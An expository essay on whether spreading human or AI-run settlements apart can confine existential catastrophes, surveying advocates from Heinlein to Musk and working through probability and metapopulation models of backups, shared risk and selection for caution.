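# Whether Distance Between Settlements Can Keep Catastrophes Local

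## The claim that distance keeps disasters local

Humanity lives on a single planet, and a large enough disaster there could kill everyone. Since at least the 1960s, writers on spaceflight have proposed putting people in many places, far enough apart that no one disaster reaches them all. The places could be planets, space habitats, remote islands or, where AI systems do the work, computing sites with no connection to each other. Some people also expect that communities which take wild risks will destroy only themselves, so that over time only the careful ones remain.

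Suppose ten settlements are spread across the solar system. A settlement here means a community or AI-run site, on Earth or in space, that governs itself and could in principle survive alone. Five allow dangerous biological experiments and five forbid them. Researchers in one of the permissive settlements, on a moon of Jupiter, breed a virus deadlier than any in nature to study it. It escapes from the laboratory, and within a month everyone in the settlement is dead. No ship leaves during that month, so the virus never reaches the other nine settlements, and they carry on.

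Humanity has survived because nine settlements have. The accident also raised the cautious share of settlements from half to five of nine, or about 56 percent. This is selection for prudence, the growth of the cautious share of settlements because reckless ones destroy themselves more often. It doesn't require anyone to learn anything. The neighbours may well take fright and tighten their rules too, but people can learn that way from a near miss, whereas selection works only through deaths.

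### What each claim needs

Other settlements survive a disaster only if a barrier stops it from reaching them. Confinement means that a disaster destroys only the settlement that caused it. Few barriers are perfect, so confinement is a matter of degree, measured by the spill, which is the chance that a disaster in one settlement also destroys any given other settlement. If the spill is zero, the virus stays on its moon. With a spill of one, ten settlements are no safer than one, and probably less safe, because ten groups of people can start the disaster that kills everyone.

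Settlements might die together because of correlated risks as well as spill. Correlated risks tend to strike many settlements together, while independent risks, such as a meteorite piercing a dome, strike each one separately. Ten settlements that bought the same model of reactor share its faults, however far apart they are and even if nothing passes between them. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Rendall (2024) quotes in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, counts disease, war and tyranny as somewhat correlated between planets, and misaligned AI and vacuum decay as almost completely correlated. Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, and its extreme form is misaligned superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the lowest energy state of space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything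 it reached.

Distance between settlements helps only if a surviving settlement can support itself once the supply ships stop. Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX's Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* points out that whether people can reproduce on another planet is untested. A commenter on Rendall's post proposed a weaker requirement, that a colony need only outlast a nuclear winter or an airborne pandemic and then return to Earth. That is enough for temporary disasters, but not for one that leaves Earth uninhabitable.

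Rendall's standard for survival is also somewhat loose. An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or the permanent loss of most of its potential. Rendall includes among his possible long-term survivors a settlement that renounces modern technology, or one that a cataclysm returns to Neolithic conditions, and he notes that only a minority of settlements need to last for humanity to have a long future. Such a settlement would prevent extinction, but if its people never regained modern technology, most of humanity's potential would still be lost.

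Selection for prudence requires all of this and four more conditions. First, settlements must differ in caution, since otherwise disasters could not favor the more cautious ones. Rendall gives some reason to expect that they would differ. Groups might leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, a few of them specifically to preserve humanity, and many of these groups would keep others out. Second, settlements must pass their caution on to the daughter settlements they found. It is less obvious that this would happen, because people who fled a dangerous world may raise grandchildren who find the rules absurd. If the daughters of careful settlements are no more careful than anyone else's, each round of founding undoes part of the increase in average caution that followed the last disaster.

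Disasters must also be frequent enough to affect the share of settlements that are cautious. If a reckless settlement destroys itself only once in a hundred thousand years, ordinary political changes will alter that share far more than the losses do. This requirement is in tension with the need for a barrier, because each disaster that destroys a reckless settlement could also spread to others.

Finally, the reckless settlements must not overrun the rest before disasters destroy the reckless ones. Settlements that are reckless in the laboratory may be reckless in everything else. In the example of ten settlements, suppose that by the time the virus kills one of the five reckless ones, each of the other four has founded an equally reckless daughter settlement. That leaves eight reckless settlements and five cautious ones. The cautious share has fallen from 50 percent to 38, even though the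 virus never spread beyond the settlement it killed. The reckless settlements could also conquer the cautious ones or take the resources those settlements would have lived on.

### The survival argument from Heinlein to Musk

Louis J. Halle, a former US State Department official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1980 that space colonies would keep humanity safe in a nuclear war. Science-fiction writers had made similar arguments much earlier, though his article is sometimes taken for the first of its kind. In a 1961 speech reprinted in Engdahl's *Space Quotes to Ponder* (2002), Robert Heinlein told a convention that once people live on more than one planet, and especially around more than one star, "there is no way now imaginable to kill off the human race". Two years later, Poul Anderson was more pessimistic about Earth, where he thought neither disarmament nor world government would guarantee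 survival while knowledge of how to cause planetary-scale harm kept spreading.

In 1975 Carolyn and Keith Henson founded the L5 Society in Tucson to promote large space stations. In an essay discussed in The Space Review's *Forces of darkness and light*, the historian Peter Westwick says the society's members offered space as an answer to both scarce resources and nuclear war. By 1976 Keith Henson was reluctantly pointing out that the solar-power satellites the society hoped for, which were part of its plan for escaping war, could also run lasers against missiles.

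The astronomer Carl Sagan gave more weight to asteroids, and in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) he concluded that every civilisation that survives long enough must become spacefaring. He thought humanity would be safer the more worlds it inhabited. In *Sagan's rationale for human spaceflight*, Huang wanted to bring this argument to a larger audience.

The physicist Stephen Hawking argued for settling space over a span of sixteen years, citing different disasters at different times. In 2001 he worried more about an engineered virus than about nuclear weapons, because a small laboratory is enough to make one (Mail & Guardian, *HUMANS ARE DONE FOR, SAYS HAWKING*, 2001). Five years later he named asteroids and nuclear war. He told the BBC that with independent colonies "our future should be safe", though he added that the colonists would have to go to another star because nowhere else in the solar system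 resembles Earth (Centauri Dreams, *Hawking*, 2006). For his Reith Lectures he argued that the chance of disaster in any one year may be low, but that over a thousand or ten thousand years it becomes a near certainty (Quartz, *Stephen Hawking*). By 2017 he was saying that spreading out might be the only thing that "saves us from ourselves" (Fortune, 2017, quoting the BBC).

Hawking's argument gives a reason to expect that some people would survive a disaster on Earth, but protecting people from themselves is harder. In a 2010 video, which Engdahl also quotes, he said that our genetic code still carries selfish and aggressive instincts that once helped our ancestors survive. Colonists would carry the same genes, so by his account the survivors would be about as dangerous as the people who caused the disaster.

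SpaceX founder Elon Musk recently called for archives of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, a more modest proposal than a colony. In an interview with Tablet magazine, he proposed them as a safeguard against natural disaster, world war and the loss of control over AI, according to Mironov (2026), in *Маск призвал защитить достижения цивилизации от глобальных катастроф*. An archive could spare the survivors of a collapse centuries of rediscovery, but it would be useless if nobody survived.

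The National Space Society, an American advocacy group, gives the fullest statement of the conditions in its *NSS Roadmap to Space Settlement Milestone 31*, which describes two routes. In the long run, settlements may become so numerous that a network of them could adapt and carry on without Earth, even if nobody had planned for it. Sooner, people could build a few settlements expressly for survival, which would do without trade, live on local materials, build the machines that produce their necessities, and seek isolation from whatever might kill them. The society would test these settlements by cutting off their supplies. It concedes that nobody knows the smallest workable population and that no identifiable business would pay for such a settlement. The milestone is complete when careful analysis concludes that "at least some settlements" would probably survive the recognised risks, regardless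 of which ones survive or how they then treat their neighbours.

Most of this writing is about how spreading out helps civilisations survive, and little of it is about selection. Where something like selection does appear, the trait it favours is expansion. Sagan's surviving civilisations are the ones that travelled. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Émile Torres, the astronomer Milan Ćirković imagines two superintelligent AIs with equal resources, one whose goal is to make spaceships and one whose goal is to make paperclips. He argues that the spaceship-maker would win any conflict, leave more descendants and fill the universe with its values, while paperclip-making would die out. But a spaceship-maker need not be careful, so the example is closer to an account of how selection for prudence fails because the fastest spreaders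 overrun everyone else. It is also hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the paper, where Ćirković argues that civilisations that have moved beyond biology will no longer be subject to natural selection.

### Three kinds of separation

Most advocates mean distance in space, which covers an enormous range. As Ćirković notes, signals take minutes or hours to cross the solar system, years or decades to reach the nearer stars, and millennia to cross the galaxy. He objects, with reason, to arguments that treat these distances alike. A colony on Mars would have little in common with one in another spiral arm.

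Barriers on Earth include oceans, mountains, ice and the walls of sealed refuges. They can remove reasons for trouble as well as block it. Rendall mentions a theory that the Amazon and similar obstacles have kept wars between South American states rare, partly because neighbours who have little contact have little to fight about. Such barriers are weak because both sides share the same air and water. Ćirković grants that refuges, food stores and DNA banks could prolong humanity's life on Earth, but the biosphere remains one system, and "uniqueness is always more fragile than multiplicity".

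The remaining kind of separation applies to AI. A compute enclave is a group of computers on which one actor runs AI, with no physical or electronic link to other computers. Distance matters little for this kind of separation. Two enclaves on the same street are well separated for software if no cable, radio link or carried disk connects them, although a flood would still destroy both.

### Three ways a disaster travels

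How much protection any of these distances gives depends on whether the disaster travels as matter, radiation or information.

Matter is the slowest of these. Viruses, fallout and missiles all need something to carry them, and a spacecraft today takes about ten years to reach Pluto. Rendall infers that settlements would have time to prepare for an attack, so war between them would be difficult and very likely pointless. He assumes that conditions in space would be defence-dominant, meaning that protecting a target takes fewer resources than destroying it. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, expects conditions to be offence-dominant in the end, with protection taking more resources than destruction. Stone accepts that war has typically favoured the defender, but points out that countries took centuries to build and nuclear weapons could destroy any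 of them within an hour. Stone extrapolates from this to the limits of technology, which is a long extrapolation because the evidence comes from one crowded planet and the targets would be light-years apart.

Distance protects against matter partly by thinning it out, but self-replicating machines do not thin out, because they build copies of themselves from local materials. A self-replicating probe also travels between planets or stars, replenishing its numbers at every stop. Stone quotes the novelist Charlie Stross, who imagines one civilisation sending out one probe with instructions to copy itself and fire lasers at any planet that shows signs of technology. Some advocates of settlement have not fully accounted for this danger. The National Space Society's *Settling Space Is the Only Sustainable Reason* lists a robot revolt and "gray goo", meaning runaway self-replicating machines of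 microscopic size, among the reasons for leaving Earth, although these are among the hazards least certain to stay on Earth.

Radiation travels at the speed of light, so it arrives without warning, but it weakens with distance as it spreads out. Stone lists superflares and supernovae as threats to a civilisation with one or a few star systems, but one spread across the galaxy would survive them. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whom Rendall quotes, warns that giant lasers might deliver destructive energy across the inner solar system in about the time a ballistic missile takes to travel between continents. He allows that distances in the outer solar system and beyond are too great for any strike to be called instantaneous.

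Information travels just as fast and can arrive intact after any distance, whether it is an ideology, the recipe for a disease or a hostile program. It does need a receiver, and Rendall builds his case on this. He thinks that if the solar system had ten settlements, there would be a reasonable chance that at least some would break off communication and enforce the ban effectively. Those settlements would be immune to anything that came only as a message. A commenter replied that a misaligned superintelligence need not restrict itself to messages, since sending a killer probe is far easier than sending a colony.

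Vacuum decay fits none of the three descriptions. Space itself would change, so settlements could not stop the change with walls or by refusing transmissions, and a warning sent at the speed of light would arrive barely ahead of it. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* quotes Ord's remark that settling more star systems gives such a disaster more opportunities to begin.

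## Probability models of many settlements

### Backups against independent risks

Suppose each settlement has a chance a of dying out in any given century, independently of the others. The chance that n settlements all die out in the same century is a^n. If a is 10 percent, two settlements have a 1 percent chance of dying out in the same century, three have a 0.1 percent chance, and six have a one in a million chance.

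Even with six settlements, the chance that all of them die in the same century reaches 63 percent over a million centuries and approaches certainty over longer periods. To have any chance of lasting indefinitely, people must keep adding settlements. In a comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Ord notes that the number of settlements needs to grow only logarithmically with time, which means adding a fixed number whenever the civilisation's age grows tenfold. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) prove this in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*.

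Let N(t) be the number of settlements in century t, and assume that survivors rebuild any lost settlement before the next century starts. Humanity survives century t with probability 1 − a^N(t), so its probability of surviving every century is the product of these terms. This infinite product is above zero only if the risks a^N(t) have a finite sum over all centuries.

If a stays at 10 percent and a civilisation starts with one settlement and adds k more for every tenfold increase in t, then N(t) = 1 + k log10(t) and the risk in century t is 0.1/t^k. The civilisation can survive forever only if these risks have a finite total, which requires k to be greater than 1. With k = 2, it has one settlement in the first century, three in the tenth, five in the hundredth and thirteen in the millionth, and its chance of surviving forever is about 84 percent. With k = 1, it has a 24 percent chance of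 lasting a million centuries but no chance of lasting forever. More dangerous settlements require faster growth, so if a is 50 percent, k has to be above 3.3.

Physics allows settlements to multiply much faster than the logarithmic rate required. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that a civilisation expanding at the speed of light could increase its number of settlements with the cube of time. The accelerating expansion of the universe would eventually put new material out of reach, but they expect causes that strike every settlement at once to become the main problem long before then.

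### Causes that strike everyone at once

Suppose a share b of each settlement's 10 percent risk comes from causes that kill all the settlements together. Those causes have a b × 10 percent chance of ending humanity each century, however many settlements there are. If b is one-tenth, that chance is 1 percent. The total risk per century is then 10 percent with one settlement, 1.8 percent with two, 1.07 percent with three and 1.01 percent with four, so a fifth would barely lower it. At 1 percent per century, humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years.

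*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* treats the future as a chain of states (industrial, multiplanetary, interstellar and so on) with a given chance of moving between them. It guesses that three to five colonies would make humanity about as secure as it would ever get. That would be right for a wide range of shared risks, because extra settlements stop helping once a^n falls to about the size of the floor. If a is 10 percent, making the shared causes ten times rarer means only one more settlement would be useful.

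Causes that reach only some of the settlements do much less harm. In an example from Sandberg and Armstrong, some of the copies always share the same fate and the rest are independent. The group that shares a fate counts as a single copy, so if five of ten settlements run on the same faulty software, the ten count as six independent ones. Building more settlements can make up for that loss, but not for a cause that reaches all of them. Sandberg and Armstrong conclude that indefinite survival is impossible unless the risk to the whole population shrinks towards zero.

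Ord's division of risks in *The Precipice* (2020) implies rough values of b, near zero for asteroid impacts, near one for misaligned AI and vacuum decay, and in between for disease, war and tyranny. He also puts the permanent adoption of bad values in the middle group, and expects that some undiscovered risks will also be correlated.

The value of b also depends on how people build the settlements. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) lists shared pathogens, software and command systems among the things that can make losses coincide. Reliance on medicines, fuel or electronic controllers from Earth has the same effect. Better engineering could remove some of these links, but not the risk from vacuum decay.

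### More settlements, more chances to start a disaster

In the models so far, the shared risk does not depend on the number of settlements. That is right for an outside event such as a nearby supernova. But if a settlement can start a disaster that kills everyone, each new settlement adds to the risk. Stone's argument in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* is based on this.

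Let g be the chance that a given settlement starts such a disaster in a given century. The chance that none of n settlements does so in T centuries is (1 − g)^(nT), which approaches zero as n or T grows, no matter how small g is. If g is one in a billion and there are 100 million inhabited star systems, the galaxy would suffer one of these disasters about every ten centuries. Stone concludes that the probability of someone triggering one is effectively 100 percent. The motive hardly matters, though Stone thinks the most likely one is a wish to end suffering across the galaxy.

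*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula for a civilisation on one planet. If E people each have a chance P per year of ending civilisation, it survives y years with chance (1 − P)^(Ey), and its median lifetime is about 0.7/(EP) years. As a stand-in for E, Sotos counted roughly 180,000 people who wrote at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing something that ended civilisation, the median lifetime would be 39 years.

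Sotos recommends treating each planet as a separate civilisation with its own E and P, because one attack need not kill them all. Stone instead adds up the dangerous actors across the whole galaxy. Both are mathematically correct, and they disagree only about whether a catastrophe on one planet would spread to others. Sotos has in mind an engineered disease, which ships would have to carry between planets, while Stone has in mind things like self-replicating probes, which could travel on their own.

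Stone's near certainty depends on two further assumptions, the first being that a galaxy-ending disaster is physically possible. If there is a 20 percent chance that no such thing exists, the long-run chance of one can't exceed 80 percent. Stone thinks it extremely likely that at least one item on the essay's list is real and lethal enough, yet told readers that the "probably" in the title meant just over 50 percent.

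The other assumption is that g does not keep falling. *Survival Strategies* (2008) works out what happens if it does. If a civilisation has a 90 percent chance of surviving its first century, and its exposure to danger falls by a tenth each century after that, its total exposure over an infinite future is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 times that of the first century. Its chance of surviving forever is therefore 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. If exposure falls by only a hundredth each century, the total is 100 times that of the first century, and the chance drops to about 0.003 percent.

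In a growing civilisation, the total exposure, ng, must fall, so g has to shrink faster than n grows. Ord's comments on Stone's essay show how demanding this is. He thinks humanity might get its risk down to 1 percent per century within a few centuries without great difficulty. To hold that level with 100 billion settled star systems, each would need a risk of no more than 0.00000000001 percent per century.

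### The safest number of settlements

Ord also offered a model that combines the benefit of backups with the danger of extra actors. In each century, every settlement has a 10 percent chance (a) of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance (g) of destroying everybody. If any settlement survives the century, it restores the others. With n settlements, the risk of losing everything in a century is approximately a^n + ng.

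Going from n to n + 1 settlements lowers the first term, a^n, by a^n(1 − a) and raises the second, ng, by g. With Ord's figures, a sixth settlement removes nine in a million of risk and adds one in a million. A seventh removes only 0.9 in a million and adds one in a million, so six is the safest number, with a total risk of seven in a million per century. Calculus gives nearly the same answer, because the slope of a^n + ng is zero when n = ln(|ln a|/g)/|ln a|, which is 6.4 for these figures.

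Beyond six settlements, the risk rises slowly. It returns to 1 percent, the level for two settlements, at about 10,000 settlements, and to 10 percent, the level for a single planet, at about 105,000. (For numbers this large, the second term has to be 1 − (1 − g)^n, because adding the settlements' risks would count some extinctions more than once.) At a million settlements, the risk is 63 percent per century. Ord calls the model overly simple and his inputs arbitrary, so other inputs are worth trying.

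| Local risk per century (a) | Shared risk per settlement per century (g) | Safest number | Total risk per century at that number | Number at which risk is back to that of one settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 2 | 3% | about 12 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 0.05% | about 1,050 |
| 10% | 1 in a million | 6 | 0.0007% | about 105,000 |
| 10% | 1 in a billion | 9 | 0.000001% | about 105 million |
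| 1% | 1 in a million | 3 | 0.0004% | about 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in a million | 19 | 0.002% | about 693,000 |

The safest number of settlements is small in every row, but the remaining risk varies enormously and depends almost entirely on g. Raising the local risk from 1 percent to 50 percent makes the remaining risk only about five times higher, because a few more backups can cover local losses. Raising g from one in a billion to one in a million makes it 700 times higher. If a is 10 percent and g is above about 9 percent, adding even a second settlement does more harm than good.

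In Ord's model a disaster either stays within one settlement or destroys them all. Many disasters would spread to some settlements but not others, and this partial spread can be surprisingly dangerous. Suppose g is zero, the local risk is still 10 percent, and each disaster has a 10 percent chance of spreading directly to each other settlement, from which it can spread again. The chance of losing every settlement in a century is then 2.8 percent with two settlements and 1.3 percent with three, so adding the first few settlements still helps. With a hundred settlements it is above 99 percent, because about ten start a disaster each century and every settlement hit can spread it to all the others. Real settlements would be farther apart as their number grew, so the chance of spread between most pairs would be far lower than 10 percent. But knowing only that this chance is "fairly low" is not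 enough to tell whether a hundred settlements are safer than three.

### Slow rebuilding and changing risks

The most important assumption in these models is that survivors resettle what has been lost. Without resettlement, six settlements that each face a 10 percent risk per century die off one by one, and the last is gone after about 24 centuries on average. With prompt resettlement, the average wait until all six fail in the same century is a million centuries. Slow rebuilding greatly increases the risk. If it takes three centuries, all six need only fail within the same three-century span. The chance of that is about one in 2,500, over a hundred times higher than the chance of losing all six over the same span with rebuilding every century.

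Three centuries may be an optimistic estimate for resettlement between stars. Survivors would need ships, spare people and an industry capable of building a habitat, and they would need to know that a distant settlement had died out. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) states that for expansion to continue, colonies must usually launch successful colony ships more often than they die out. It also concludes that threats to a spacefaring species decrease as the species grows, which is true only on the left side of Ord's curve.

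The Neolithic and isolated settlements that Rendall counts as survivors could outlive a catastrophe, but they wouldn't be much use for rebuilding lost settlements. A Neolithic people can't refound a colony on another moon, and a settlement that refuses every signal may not learn that another has been lost.

g is also unlikely to be the same for every settlement or at every time. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) argues that groups which lose touch drift apart in ideology and technology, so the risk of one wiping out another grows with time and with the number of separations. The paper gives no rate. The number of pairs of settlements grows roughly with the square of n, so if each pair had a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting a war that killed everyone, the total risk per century would reach 63 percent at about 1,400 settlements instead of a million.

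Ord sees ways to improve the odds of survival. Some settlements could have no people at all, or people living with fairly simple technology, or people in virtual worlds who could not affect anything outside. These would count towards n in the first term of the formula but not in the second. He also doubts that population affects the risk in the same way as the number of settlements. A well-governed star system can restrain its least responsible citizens, so doubling its population need not double the chance that it triggers a disaster, whereas doubling the number of self-governing systems might, since any one of them could decide to neglect safety. On this view g depends more on governments than on individuals, and Sotos's count of 180,000 scientists would overstate the danger wherever a government can keep track of them.

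### Whether settlement would come in time

These models assume the settlements already exist. The philosopher David Thorstad asks whether settlement could reduce risk soon enough, and by enough, to matter. His *High risk, low reward* criticizes people who think both that the risk of existential catastrophe is very high, say 20 percent this century, and that reducing it has astronomical value. If every century carries the same risk r and has the same value v, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At 20 percent, that equals the value of four centuries, which is far from astronomical.

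Thorstad's opponents can avoid this result if humanity is in what Sagan called the "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by a safe one. But the period has to be short and the safety afterwards has to be extreme. Thorstad values an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18 percent. If the perils last two centuries and risk then falls to 0.1 percent per century, the action is worth 16 centuries of life at today's value. If they last twenty centuries and risk then falls to the same level, it is worth 0.4 centuries. If they last two centuries but the later risk is 1 percent per century, it is worth 1.6 centuries.

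Thorstad thinks settlement fails on both counts. It would protect people well against natural disasters, since asteroids are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord, whose estimates Thorstad uses, puts all natural risk at one in 10,000 this century, climate change at one in 1,000 and total risk at one in six. Eliminating natural and climate risk would lower the total only from 16.7 percent to 16.6 percent. Most of the rest comes from engineered diseases and misaligned AI, and Thorstad finds it hard to believe that the distance to Mars would stop either one if it could kill everyone on Earth.

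Thorstad allows that settlements many light-years apart might have years to prepare for a spreading catastrophe, but he expects such settlements to be many millennia away. At a risk of 20 percent per century, humanity has a 33 percent chance of lasting five more centuries and a 1 percent chance of lasting twenty. Turyshev shows that even a short delay matters. For example, the chance of losing everyone on Earth over the next century might be 1 percent, spread evenly over the years, and a settlement might have a 90 percent chance of surviving such an event. A settlement ready today would then cut the risk of losing everyone by 0.9 percentage points, while one that takes thirty years to become self-sufficient would cut it by 0.63 points.

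Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives the best reply on the numbers. It argues that nobody knows the rate of extinction, and that this uncertainty greatly improves the long-run odds of survival. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 percent per year, which leaves one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high, which would make the risk 0.01 percent or less. Someone who finds 0.1 and 0.01 percent equally credible should average the two chances of survival, which gives 18 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that Ng is right. Averaging the two rates instead gives 0.055 percent per year, which wrongly puts the chance of lasting that long at 0.4 percent.

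Rendall adds that some dangers come only once. Humanity faces the risk of nuclear war every year, but superintelligent AI may arrive only once, and if humanity survives that, much of the risk from it may be gone. He puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at five or ten percent. When a reader asked why he hadn't chosen 0.5 or 50 percent, he said the figure was a subjective judgement, though he was fairly confident that 0.5 was too low. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues instead that future years might hold so much value that reducing existential risk is worthwhile even if humanity is doomed in the end. This argument doesn't address whether settlement makes survival more likely.

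In Thorstad's own formula, Rendall's 5 percent chance of later safety can make reducing risk today very valuable, but only if that safety is nearly perfect. If the perils last five centuries and there is a 5 percent chance that risk then falls to one in 10,000 per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about four centuries of life. If risk instead falls to one in a billion, the same cut is worth about 400,000 centuries. Rendall's estimate covers anything that might bring such safety, including a benign superintelligence that suppresses every other danger, so it is not an estimate of what settlement could do. For ten settlements to reach one in a billion in Ord's model, each could have at most about a one-in-ten-billion chance per century of starting a disaster that kills everyone.

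## Evolutionary models of reckless and cautious settlements

The probability models treat all settlements as equally dangerous, so they can't show whether careful ones come to outnumber careless ones. Ecologists have worked on a similar problem since 1969, when Richard Levins modelled a species that lives on many separate patches of habitat. His model tracks only whether each patch is occupied, not how many animals live there. Populations die out on some patches, and migrants from occupied patches start new populations on empty ones. The same equations apply to settlements if each patch represents a site where people or AI systems could live.

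### Competition for empty sites

Let p be the share of sites that are occupied. Let e be the rate at which settlements die, and c the rate at which each would found daughters if every other site were empty. Daughters that arrive at an occupied site fail, so only a share 1 − p of the attempts succeed, and

dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − ep.

*The model by Levins (1969)* notes that this is mathematically the same as the logistic equation, which describes a single population growing towards a ceiling. Growth stops when the empty share of sites equals e/c. If e is larger than c, the species dies out however many good sites remain. *Rapid Diversity Loss of Competing Animal Species in Well-Connected Landscapes* uses this threshold to explain why breaking up a habitat can drive a species extinct.

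Now let two types compete for the same sites, and suppose that neither can take a site from the other. Each type grows at its own c times the empty share, minus its own e. It therefore needs an empty share of e/c just to replace its losses. The type with the lower ratio can go on growing when the sites are already too full for its rival, and it fills them until the rival dies out. To prove this, divide each type's growth rate by its c and subtract one from the other. The empty share cancels, leaving

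(1/c₁) d(ln p₁)/dt − (1/c₂) d(ln p₂)/dt = e₂/c₂ − e₁/c₁.

The right-hand side is constant, and it is positive if type 1 has the lower ratio. In that case, the gap between the two scaled logarithms grows without bound. Since p₁ can't exceed 1, p₂ must approach zero. *Sink Habitats Can Alter Ecological Outcomes* proves a similar result for two species competing for breeding sites in a uniform landscape, where one always excludes the other.

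This illustration was made for this text, and its round numbers are not estimates. There are 100 sites. Every settlement has a 1 percent chance per decade of dying from background causes, and reckless settlements have a further 4 percent chance per decade of destroying themselves. The founding rate is 0.10 per decade for cautious settlements and 0.20 for reckless ones, perhaps because reckless settlements skip safety checks.

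To replace their losses, cautious settlements need 0.01/0.10, or 10 percent, of the sites to be empty, and reckless ones need 0.05/0.20, or 25 percent. Alone, the cautious would fill 90 sites and the reckless 75. If a few cautious settlers arrive among 75 reckless settlements, the 25 empty sites let the cautious grow by 1.5 percent per decade. Once they have reduced the empty sites to 10, each reckless settlement founds an average of only 0.02 new settlements per decade and has a 5 percent chance of dying out. To win, each reckless settlement would need a founding rate above 0.50 per decade, five times the cautious rate.

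But reckless settlements gain on cautious ones whenever more than 40 of the 100 sites are empty, because their extra founding (0.10 times the empty share) then exceeds their extra losses (0.04). If one settlement of each type starts among 98 empty sites, the reckless outnumber the cautious for about the first 1,200 years.

### Disasters that spill over

In the model so far, each disaster destroys only the settlement where it starts. We now add a probability s, the spill, that a disaster also destroys any given other settlement. R reckless settlements cause 0.04R disasters per decade, so every settlement, reckless or cautious, faces an extra loss of 0.04Rs per decade.

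This extra loss falls equally on both types, but spill still helps the reckless because it keeps more sites empty, and in the illustration the reckless fill empty sites twice as fast as the cautious. If both types founded settlements at the same rate, there would be fewer settlements of each, and the cautious would still take over.

Suppose the reckless hold all the occupied sites. Write E for the empty share and L for the loss from spill. The reckless population is steady when

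0.20E = 0.05 + L,

and a few cautious newcomers can just replace their own losses when

0.10E = 0.01 + L.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.10E = 0.04, so E is 0.4 and L is 0.03. The reckless then hold 60 sites and cause 2.4 disasters per decade. For those disasters to add 3 percent to everyone's losses, s must be 0.03/2.4, or 1.25 percent.

When the spill is above 1.25 percent, a cautious minority can no longer displace a reckless majority, but a cautious majority can still keep reckless newcomers from taking over. With 90 cautious settlements and 10 empty sites, the newcomers lose more settlements than they establish, and there are too few of them to clear much space by accident. The outcome therefore depends on which type was common first. If 60 sites are occupied and the spill is 2.5 percent, the tipping point is 30 settlements of each type. At 5 percent, it is 15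 reckless settlements and 45 cautious ones.

*Synthetic Ecosystems* describes this behaviour, called bistability, in the standard equations for two competing populations, where either can exclude the other depending on their starting numbers. *Sink Habitats Can Alter Ecological Outcomes* shows that, like spill, poor sites where a population survives only because migrants keep arriving can make the winner whichever species is established first. Such sites can also reverse which species wins. Early space settlements that depend on supplies from Earth might well be sites of this kind.

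The threshold is very sensitive to how much faster the reckless found settlements.

| Reckless founding rate per decade (cautious rate 0.10) | Sites the reckless hold at the threshold | Spill above which a cautious minority cannot displace them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 or less | – | none |
| 0.15 | 20 | 8.75% |
| 0.20 | 60 | 1.25% |
| 0.30 | 80 | 0.31% |
| 0.40 | 87 | 0.10% |
| above 0.50 | – | the reckless win without any spill |

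The threshold also depends on the number of sites within reach of a disaster. With 1,000 sites instead of 100, there are ten times as many disasters, and the threshold falls from 1.25 percent to 0.125 percent. The calculation assumes that a settlement destroyed by spill doesn't pass the disaster on. If it does, with the same chance s for each neighbour, the threshold for 100 sites drops to about 0.7 percent.

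### What the site model leaves out

The equations use average rates, which can mislead when numbers are small. Without any spill, a lone cautious settlement among 75 reckless ones should multiply and eventually take over. But each decade it founds an average of only 0.025 daughter settlements and has a 1 percent chance of dying, so there is a 40 percent chance that its whole line dies out first.

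Averages also don't show how losses are distributed. A spill of 1.25 percent could mean that each disaster destroys an occasional neighbour, or that one disaster in eighty kills everybody, as in Ord's model. The site equations are the same in both cases. But 75 reckless settlements have three disasters per decade between them, so in the second case everyone would be dead after about 270 years on average, whichever type of settlement was winning.

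The founding and loss rates may not be independent of each other either. *The model by Levins (1969)* points out that sending out migrants makes a local population more likely to die out. A settlement that gives half its engineers and spare parts to its daughter settlements has fewer of both for its own repairs. This would help cautious settlements if they also found new ones more slowly.

The assumption that no one conquers a living settlement matters more. Levins and David Culver later developed a version in which the stronger type can seize sites from the weaker. Yamauchi, Ito and Shibasaki (2021), in *Colonization process determines species diversity via competitive quasi‐exclusion*, extend it to many species and find that several can coexist, provided that the weaker ones produce more offspring. If the reckless in the illustration could take cautious settlements as easily as they settle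 empty sites, they would hold 75 sites permanently. The cautious would die out, however safe their laboratories were, unless they founded more than 0.64 settlements per decade, over six times their actual rate.

### How slowly selection works

Suppose reckless and cautious settlements start new settlements at the same rate and differ only in the 4 percent of reckless settlements that destroy themselves each decade. The ratio of reckless to cautious settlements then shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.04t), with t in decades. It halves in ln 2/0.04 = 17.3 decades, or about 170 years. In the last 170 years, Japan has gone from rule by shoguns to an empire to a democracy, and selection between settlements would have to have an effect despite political changes that large.

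If the two types start in equal numbers, 12 percent of settlements would still be reckless after five centuries, and the share would fall to 1 percent only after about 1,150 years. Change is slowest when nearly all settlements are of one type, including when nearly all are reckless and selection is most needed. The reckless share, f, falls by about 4 percent × f(1 − f) per decade, which is one percentage point when the types are equally common but only 0.04 points when 99 percent of settlements are reckless.

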